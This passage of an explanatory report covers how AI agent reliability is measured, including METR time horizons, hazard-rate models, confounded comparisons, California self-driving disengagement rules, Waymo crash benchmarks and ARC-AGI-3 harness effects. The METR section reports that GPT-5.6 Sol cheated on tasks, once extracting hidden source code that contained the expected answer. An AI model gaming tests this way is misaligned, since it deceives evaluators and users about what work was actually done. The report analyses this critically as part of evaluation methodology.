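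| Claude Opus 4.6, newer release | 664 min | 68 min | 20 seconds |

GPT-5 is the same model in both rows, but its 50% horizon doubled and its extrapolated 99% horizon fell by more than half when the set of tasks and runs changed. In the newer release, Opus 4.6's horizon is three times Gemini 3 Pro's at 50% but about a seventh of it at 99%. This does not show that Gemini is more reliable on short tasks, because Zhao gives no intervals for the slopes and a small change in slope is enough to reverse the order.

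METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If the scoring program were wrong on 2% of short tasks, for instance, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Ord calculated that, with a seven-month doubling time and a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives, the delay would be about two years, or nearly three if success rates followed a log-logistic curve with slope 0.8 instead.

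These delays assume that the slope stays the same as models improve, which doesn't seem to hold in Zhao's fits. Among the ten strongest models in the newer release, the 50% horizon ranges from 100 to 1,029 minutes, and the 80% horizon rises roughly sixfold over that range. The extrapolated 99% horizons lie between 20 seconds and 2.3 minutes and show no clear rise. That may reflect errors in the human times, which tend to flatten a fitted curve, rather than a lack of progress. Either way, a doubling of the 50% horizon is weak evidence that the 99% horizon has also doubled.

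### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Ord's half-life is attractive partly because it suggests why success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a long task is a chain of subtasks, any of which can ruin the result, doubling its length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

But a constant hazard predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR's ratios are closer to a quarter or a fifth. Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

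Later analyses used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during a task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Zhao reports that Fergus Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models in a January 2026 blog post. In February 2026, Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

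For a given 50% horizon, a declining hazard makes short tasks less reliable than a constant one would, because more of the risk comes early. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a κ of 0.9 gives a 99% horizon of 6.5 minutes, and a κ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds.

METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can fall more slowly at long lengths even if the agent's risk of failure never drops as it works on a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

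| Task length | Easy kind | Hard kind | Average | Prediction from the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The last column shows what a single constant hazard would predict. The average falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. An analyst who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes steadier as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

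Zhao proved how little the curve can settle. In Zhao's model, the success rate on a task is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task, and k describes the hazard within a task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k equal to β or higher, given a suitable spread of difficulty. With a slope of 0.8, k could therefore be 0.8, 1 or 2, and the horizon curve would be identical in all three cases. The same holds for Weibull curves, with κ in place of β, so a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

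If a log-logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its slope is below 1, and the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is at most about 3/16 of its 50% horizon, so we can't tell from its published horizons whether its hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. But this part of the argument is short and follows from established results in statistics, so other researchers can easily check it. It shows that Hamilton and Ord's evidence couldn't support their conclusion about agents, not that the conclusion was wrong.

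### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task help because they hold its difficulty fixed. If runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The chance of succeeding twice in two attempts at a task equals the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Researchers can therefore estimate k by comparing the 50% horizon for one success with the 50% horizon for two out of two. If the one-success horizon is four hours, the two-success horizon is one hour when k is 0.5, two hours when k is 1, and 2.8 hours when k is 2.

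Zhao applied this to METR's data, using 1/k, which is below 1 when the hazard rises. The table counts the strongest models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose 95% interval for 1/k was entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people had timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

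No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a declining hazard, though Zhao points out that this isn't evidence against one. The evidence for a rising hazard is quite strong in the older data but not in the newer data, where it disappears once the analysis leaves out tasks with estimated times.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Given a task's difficulty, its runs must be independent, or at least those from different batches must be. If runs share a fault, they agree more often than independent runs would, and the hazard appears to rise when it doesn't. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun must not distort it, and the overall curve must be log-logistic.

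The most doubtful assumption is that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. But in METR's suite, a typical one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, while an eight-hour task is to speed up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips. If longer tasks also tend to be harder per minute, k will exceed 1 even if the hazard is constant within each task.

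The distinction affects how to supervise an agent. If the hazard really rises as the agent works, splitting a long job into separate short ones should help. If some tasks are much harder than others, it would be better to identify the hard ones and give them to a person.

### A typical task or a random one?

An 80% horizon can also mean two things because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are as hard for an agent as is typical for their human time, a quarter are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and a quarter are only as hard as typical tasks a quarter as long. Suppose also that the agent always completes tasks up to the difficulty of a typical four-hour task and never completes harder ones.

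On a typical task, the agent always succeeds up to four hours, so its 80% horizon is four hours. On a task picked at random, its success rate is 100% up to one hour, because the agent completes even the hardest quarter of tasks at those lengths. Beyond one hour the rate drops to 75%, so the 80% horizon is one hour. The 50% horizon is four hours in both cases.

Jonas Moss estimated the size of this effect in METR's data in a February 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum. His model gave each task its own difficulty in addition to the time it takes humans. According to Zhao's summary, switching between typical and random tasks changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. In the post's title, Moss calls METR's 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off".

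Whether the published figures are wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Someone about to hand over an unfamiliar job can't tell whether it is typical, so they need the random-task horizon. METR fits its curve to the results of all its tasks together, which gives something closer to that horizon. The typical-task horizon would suit a company that has already identified and removed the tasks its agent finds unusually hard.

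### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for counting failures can matter more than the curve. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

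| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. METR regards none of them as a robust measurement because the result depends so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Leaving out the cheated runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain an upper limit of more than five working years. The two higher values are also far above 16 hours, the level at which METR considers its suite unreliable. The rate of cheating may depend on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task, so a different test setup could change all three values.

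For someone who wants finished work, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three figures, because a program that passes its tests by exploiting them doesn't do what they asked for. It is less suitable as an upper limit on what the model can do, because some of the cheated tasks may have been within its abilities. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Anyone who quotes a horizon for a model that cheats should also give the share of runs in which it cheated.

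### Experiments that change the length of one kind of task

A direct way to study the effect of length is to add steps while keeping the kind of task the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running totals, and models became less accurate as the steps went on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did the same with nine models, four kinds of task and 10,664 runs. All nine models were well behind the strongest ones of 2026.

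In the task closest to ordinary agent work, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. If the model had the same chance of failing at every link it reached, doubling the number of links would square the success rate.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links if the hazard were constant after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
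| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

The three larger models did much worse at 16 links than a constant hazard would predict. GPT-4o-mini dropped sharply earlier, between 4 and 8 links. A tester who stopped at 4 links would have had no reason to prefer DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4o-mini.

This is better evidence of a rising hazard than METR's curve, because the longer task just adds more of the same kind of work. But the samples were small. Every rate in Mittal's results for this task is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests 15 runs each, and one of the smaller models did better at 16 links (33%) than at 4 (7%).

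Mittal also gives a weaker argument for a rising hazard. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, which a hazard rate excludes, and Mittal found that models rarely recovered from an error. Accuracy would fall in the same way if the hazard were constant and errors carried forward.

Mittal compared three curve shapes across all four kinds of task. The curve that assumes a constant success rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, the model's success rate was nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped suddenly.

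Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text caused the decline. When Mittal shortened the history a model could see, success fell faster as steps increased. When the model received all the steps in one prompt, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as usual. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps caused the decline. The results fit that conclusion, although shortening the history may also have removed information the models needed.

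Mittal's projections for longer tasks need more caution. They are supposedly calculated as 0.61ⁿ, where 0.61 is the average success rate per step and n is the number of steps, but they don't match that formula.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61ⁿ | Rate per step that would give the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 0.897 |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 0.934 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 0.946 |
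| 30 | 30% | almost 0 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 24% | almost 0 | 0.986 |

No single rate per step fits all five projections. Mittal doesn't state the calculation, but may have projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. If so, the 24% at 100 steps would mean that roughly a quarter of the combinations almost never failed while most of the others almost always did. The projections shouldn't serve as forecasts for a 100-step job. Even if this explanation is right, they would describe a mixture of agents and tasks that nobody would deploy.

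### Success rates by length band

The simplest alternative to a horizon is to give the success rate for each range of task lengths. OpenAI did this for its agents' work on its own research, as the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
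| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A manager with a six-hour job can read the relevant figure from the table, without a fitted curve or any assumption about hazard rates. The table also shows that nobody has reported figures for ten-minute or week-long tasks.

These rates are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. But the two sets of figures measure different things, since OpenAI's staff chose which jobs to give their agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have chosen different jobs as the models improved, so the rise since March could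 be larger or smaller than the improvement in the agents.

Bands are less convenient for tracking progress over several years, because each one eventually reaches nearly 100%. A horizon can keep growing as long as the tester adds longer tasks. A developer can publish both. The 50% and 80% horizons are reasonable summaries if the test included plenty of tasks shorter and longer than each horizon, and the bands let readers check the curve against the results.

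Neither removes the effect of the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models for users. An agent tested mostly on monitoring would have a much longer horizon than the same agent tested mostly on writing that code.

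## How can systems be compared when they ran under different conditions?

Suppose a company gives two agents 1,000 jobs each. System A gets mostly easy jobs and system B mostly hard ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs | 855 of 900 (95%) | 291 of 300 (97%) |
| Hard runs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 455 of 700 (65%) |
| All runs | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 746 of 1,000 (74.6%) |

B does better on both kinds of job, yet its overall success rate is about 17 points lower. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the two systems differ in condition mix, the share of a system's runs that falls under each condition. If B had kept its own success rate on each kind of job but had A's mix of jobs, it would have succeeded in 93.8% of runs. The difference in mix therefore adds 19.2 points to A's apparent lead, and B's better performance reduces it by 2.3.

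This can happen without any dishonesty. A manager who trusts B more will tend to give it the harder jobs, and B will then look worse in the log even though it is the better agent.

### Reweighting to a common mix

Standardisation means reweighting each system's results to the same mix of conditions before comparing them. With half the weight on easy jobs and half on hard ones, A scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, and B scores 81%. B leads under both conditions, so it would lead under any common mix, by anywhere from 2 percentage points if all the jobs were easy to 5 if they were all hard.

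Both systems need runs under every condition in the common mix. If A had never attempted any hard jobs, its log would contain no information about how well it does them, and the two systems could be compared fairly only on the easy ones.

Each condition also needs enough runs, because reweighting can give a small sample a large effect on the score. A's 100 hard runs are a tenth of its log but half of its standardised score, so each one counts five times as much. Eight more successes among them would put A ahead, at 81.5%. If A's true success rate on hard jobs is 60%, chance alone would put its number of successes at least eight away from the expected 60, in either direction, about one time in eight.

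The common mix needs a justification too, and the best one is that it matches the user's expected work. Equal weights are convenient, but a company whose jobs are 90% easy should compare 91.5% with 93.8%. A seller who picks the mix after seeing the results can more than double B's lead.

Even a well-chosen mix can't correct for differences within a category. If B's hard jobs were harder than A's, the standardised figures would still be unfair to B. Defining categories by facts known before the run also helps. "Jobs that took over an hour" is a poor category, because the same job could fall inside it for a weak agent that takes two hours and outside it for a good agent that takes 20 minutes.

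### Miles per disengagement

Ranking self-driving car companies by their test reports is a well-known unfair comparison of this kind. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing on California's public roads had to report each year how far their cars drove and how often the cars "disengaged" from automated driving. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives an MTBF in miles, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026).

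The companies' figures were hard to compare partly because each company chose its own roads. Suppose a car disengages once per 20,000 miles on freeways and once per 2,000 miles on city streets. A company that does 90% of its driving on freeways would report about 10,500 miles per disengagement, while a company that uses the same car but does 90% of its driving on city streets would report about 2,200.

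The definition of a disengagement also left room for judgement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the replacement rules, describes the old reporting requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could therefore report very different numbers if they followed different readings.

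Supervision also differed. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. A driverless car has no test driver on board who might take over as a precaution, so its disengagements are not equivalent to those of a supervised car. The reports also left out testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

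Finally, the figure gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, or to test on roads their cars already handled well, since either could improve it. The California DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and said it wanted data that reflected the cars' performance instead of conservative safety practices.

### What California requires now

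The California DMV adopted the replacement rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies now have to report several kinds of event separately.

| Report | What a company must count |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
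| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |
| Miles | The distance each vehicle drives in automated mode |
| Crashes | The crashes that federal rules require companies to report |

For testing permits, the California DMV requires monthly reports of system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. The hard-braking reports apply only to testing, while the others also apply to commercial service. Each failure report must give the cause, the time and the location to within about ten metres. Companies must report a system failure even if their simulations suggest it would have ended harmlessly.

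These rules are a clear improvement, but they still don't allow a fair ranking. Testing companies must report supervised and driverless miles separately, but they don't have to break down their miles by type of road. An analyst could use the coordinates to count a company's failures on freeways, but couldn't calculate its failures per freeway mile. The braking figures have the same problem, because they cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, while the mileage covers all roads. A company that drives mostly on slower streets will therefore report few braking events per mile however its cars behave. Requiring companies to report miles by road type and speed limit would fix both problems.

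The new definitions will also exclude some disruptions. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly reports that the cars eventually completed their trips. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person has to drive or retrieve the car, so many of these stops might not have counted.

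### Matching Waymo's cars with human drivers

Comparing a driverless car with human drivers raises the same problem, because the average American driver uses different roads from a city taxi. Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with human benchmarks. It builds each benchmark in several steps:

- It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the areas where its cars operate.
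- It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use in the comparison, which excludes freeways.
- For crashes with any reported injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police.
- It reweights the result within each city towards the areas where its own cars drive most.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because the car would not be counted in police records either.

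By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
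| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The overall benchmark of 3.77 is the average of the five local benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's miles. This is standardisation with Waymo's own driving as the common mix, so it estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had on the trips Waymo made. It doesn't show how Waymo's cars would do on trips people make elsewhere, such as on rural roads in winter.

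Matching by place makes a large difference. The human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco record with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after receiving a police report that confirms it, so a few late reports could noticeably change the percentage.

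### Independent checks and criticisms

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the main result. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes. They judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, including 64 with Waymo cars in driverless operation.

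Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each crash, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

The two studies disagree about individual cities, though. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it found a crash rate 4% above the human rate. Waymo's figures show the largest reduction in San Francisco. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's reweighting towards busier streets may raise the San Francisco benchmark. The studies agree closely on injury crashes, for which IIHS found a reduction of 81%. A city official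 deciding whether to admit driverless taxis should give more weight to the overall agreement than to either study's ranking of cities.

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but it couldn't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage and only Waymo volunteers it. An older study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared crash rates within San Francisco. Test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than the human benchmark and driverless Cruise cars considerably more often, a difference that pooling the two companies' results would have hidden.

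Another way to compare systems without mileage figures is to look at what share of their crashes each type makes up, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to the federal regulator. But a high share doesn't necessarily mean a high rate. Waymo has 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, yet they make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the benchmark. Their share is higher because Waymo's rate of intersection crashes is lower than the benchmark by even more, 96%.

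Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to the choice of human drivers. They argue that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data provide a partial test of this argument. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues, who compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of all drivers and then with those of people driving the newest cars.

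| Reduction in claims | Compared with all drivers | Compared with drivers of the newest cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap. Whether the benchmark should include distracted drivers depends on the decision it will inform. A city that expects driverless taxis to replace ordinary trips should compare them with ordinary drivers, including distracted ones. An engineer who wants to know whether the software drives better than an alert person needs a stricter benchmark that excludes distracted drivers.

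According to Infobae, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that summary safety figures can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The 1,593 stops during the power cut support his point, because they don't appear in any injury rate. They are a separate kind of failure and don't make the injury comparison wrong, so a city should ask for both figures.

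### The scaffold is a condition too

A language-model agent's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. For example, in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent plays as well as whether it finishes, so neither score is a success rate. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent that wastes many actions before finishing a level gets less credit than one that finishes quickly. The 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra failed 37.3% of its games, and the 99.9% doesn't mean three nines of reliability.

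ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. The Standard harness carries over only the notes that the model writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning, and it compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
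|---|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort levels, "max" and "high", so the 37.2-point difference between them is not the effect of the harness at either level. Across effort levels, scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness.

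Such differences can easily be lost when people repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had published. It put Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

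Sol would probably also have done better with different software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for Sol in a harness that kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between providers and the Provider Adapter harness as a test of what a model can do with its provider's own tools. This division is sensible, but a shared harness doesn't affect all models equally. If the harness doesn't retain reasoning, performance will drop more for a model trained to rely on it than for one that keeps good notes. Buyers should give most weight to results from the harness they plan to use, and researchers comparing models should test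 each model in both harnesses.

### Designing a fair comparison

Standardisation corrects only for conditions that someone recorded. If the tester controls the runs, it's better to prevent the differences in the first place.

Giving every system the same tasks removes differences in task difficulty. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 200 tasks. Both succeed on 150 and both fail on 30, while A alone succeeds on 5 and B alone on 15. Their success rates are 77.5% and 82.5%, and the gap comes entirely from the 20 tasks on which their results differ. The typical chance error in that 5-point gap is about 2.2 points, compared with about 4 points if each agent had attempted a separate random set of 200 tasks. Time limits, permitted retries and access to tools should also be the same, unless they are part of the comparison.

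The order of the runs should be random. If a tester runs system A on Monday and system B on Tuesday, and a website that both need is slow on Tuesday, B will look worse because of the timing. Shuffling spreads such problems, including ones the tester never notices, across both systems. With few runs, it's safer to shuffle within small blocks that each contain one run of every system, because a simple shuffle can still put most of A's runs early.

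The tester also has to restore the environment between runs. In the AISI tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Random order makes it less likely that one system gets all the benefit, but it doesn't make such runs independent.

Operators should not know which system is running, as in the PhAIL robot tests. An operator who expects a robot to fail may step in earlier or place objects less carefully. Similarly, people who judge borderline results from language-model agents should not know which agent produced them. Blinding won't always work, since people may recognize a robot by its speed or an agent by its writing style, but it takes little effort to try.

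When several conditions matter, the tester can run every system under every condition, as *ShellBench* did with twelve models in five scaffolds. The number of runs grows quickly with this approach. For example, testing four agents in three scaffolds on 50 tasks, with three runs per task, takes 1,800 runs. If that is too many, the tester should at least run all the systems under one shared condition and avoid comparing results that differ in two respects at once.

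Researchers usually can't assign drivers to roads at random, which is why Waymo's benchmarks need so much adjustment. But a ride-hailing company that used both human drivers and driverless cars could randomly assign them to suitable trips. It would then know that the two groups had similar routes, weather and traffic, without having to model any of them.

### When the better system depends on the condition

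System and condition interact when the gap between two systems changes from one condition to another. In the first example, B leads A by 2 points on easy jobs and 5 on hard ones, so the interaction changes the size of B's lead but not which system is better.

Whether B's advantage over A grows with difficulty can depend on the scale. In percentage points, the advantage is larger on hard jobs, where the failure rates differ by 5 points (40% against 35%), than on easy ones, where they differ by 2 (5% against 3%). Measured by the ratio of failure rates, it is larger on easy jobs, where A fails 1.67 times as often as B, compared with 1.14 times on hard ones.

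If the order of the systems changes, it changes on both of those scales. Suppose agent C succeeds on 98% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, while agent D succeeds on 94% and 62%. They tie at 86% when three-quarters of the jobs are easy, so C is better for a company with a larger share of easy jobs and D for one with a smaller share. The claim that C is more reliable than D is incomplete unless it states the mix of easy and hard jobs. Two of the PhAIL robots also swapped ranks when a bin blocked the camera's view.

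A tester should therefore publish the results for each condition and, if the systems' ranking changes between conditions, the mix of conditions at which they tie. Readers can then weight the results by their own mix, which may be very different from the tester's.

If the company can tell easy jobs from hard ones in advance, it can also use both agents, giving the easy jobs to C and the hard ones to D. With three-quarters of its jobs easy, its success rate would rise from 86% with either agent alone to 89% with both.

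## How should results from several conditions be combined?

Suppose a company tests two agents on equal numbers of typed, scanned and handwritten invoices.

| Success rate | Typed | Scanned | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| System B | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Both agents had the same mix of conditions, so the comparison is fair. But which one looks more reliable depends on how the company combines the three results.

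| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 96.3% | 97% | B |
| Overall MTBF | 27 runs | 33 runs | B |
| Success in the worst condition | 90% | 97% | B |
| Chance of one success in each condition | 89% | 91% | B |
| Arithmetic mean of the three MTBFs | 370 runs | 33 runs | A |
| Geometric mean of the three MTBFs | 100 runs | 33 runs | A |
| Average nines | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
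| Conditions won | 2 | 1 | A |

On any one type of invoice, the same system would lead on success rate, MTBF and nines. Here the leader depends on the measure because A's near-perfect results on typed invoices count for much more in an average of MTBFs or nines than in an average of success rates.

### Averaging failure rates and averaging MTBFs

With 1,000 invoices of each type, A fails 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times and B fails 90 times, so B has the higher average success rate and the higher overall MTBF (3,000/90 = 33 runs, against 3,000/111 = 27). These two rules always rank systems in the same order when the systems process the same mix of invoices, because the overall MTBF is 1 divided by the average failure rate. They suit a company that wants as few failures as possible, if every failure costs about the same.

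If failures cost more on some types of invoice than on others, the company should add up those costs instead. Mistakes on typed invoices could be expensive, for example, if nobody checks them. A is the cheaper system if a failure on a typed invoice costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a failure on the other types.

A's MTBFs on the three types are 1,000, 100 and 10 runs, and their arithmetic mean is 370. A company that read this as one failure per 370 invoices would expect 8 failures in 3,000 invoices and get 111. When the conditions are equally common, the correct average is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/1,000 + 1/100 + 1/10) = 27, which equals the overall MTBF.

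The arithmetic mean answers a different question, which is how many invoices an agent would process per office if three offices each handled one type of invoice and stopped using the agent after its first failure. A would average 370 invoices per office and B only 33, but A would still process only about ten for the office with handwritten invoices.

The arithmetic mean also gives the most weight to improvements where they matter least. If A went from 99.9% to 99.99% on typed invoices, its arithmetic mean would rise from 370 to 3,370, although this would prevent less than one failure in 3,000 invoices. Going from 90% to 95% on handwritten invoices would prevent 50 failures in the same 3,000 but raise the mean only from 370 to 373.

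### Geometric means

The geometric mean of A's three MTBFs is the cube root of 1,000 × 100 × 10, or 100 runs. Averaging nines always gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, because the average number of nines is the logarithm of that mean.

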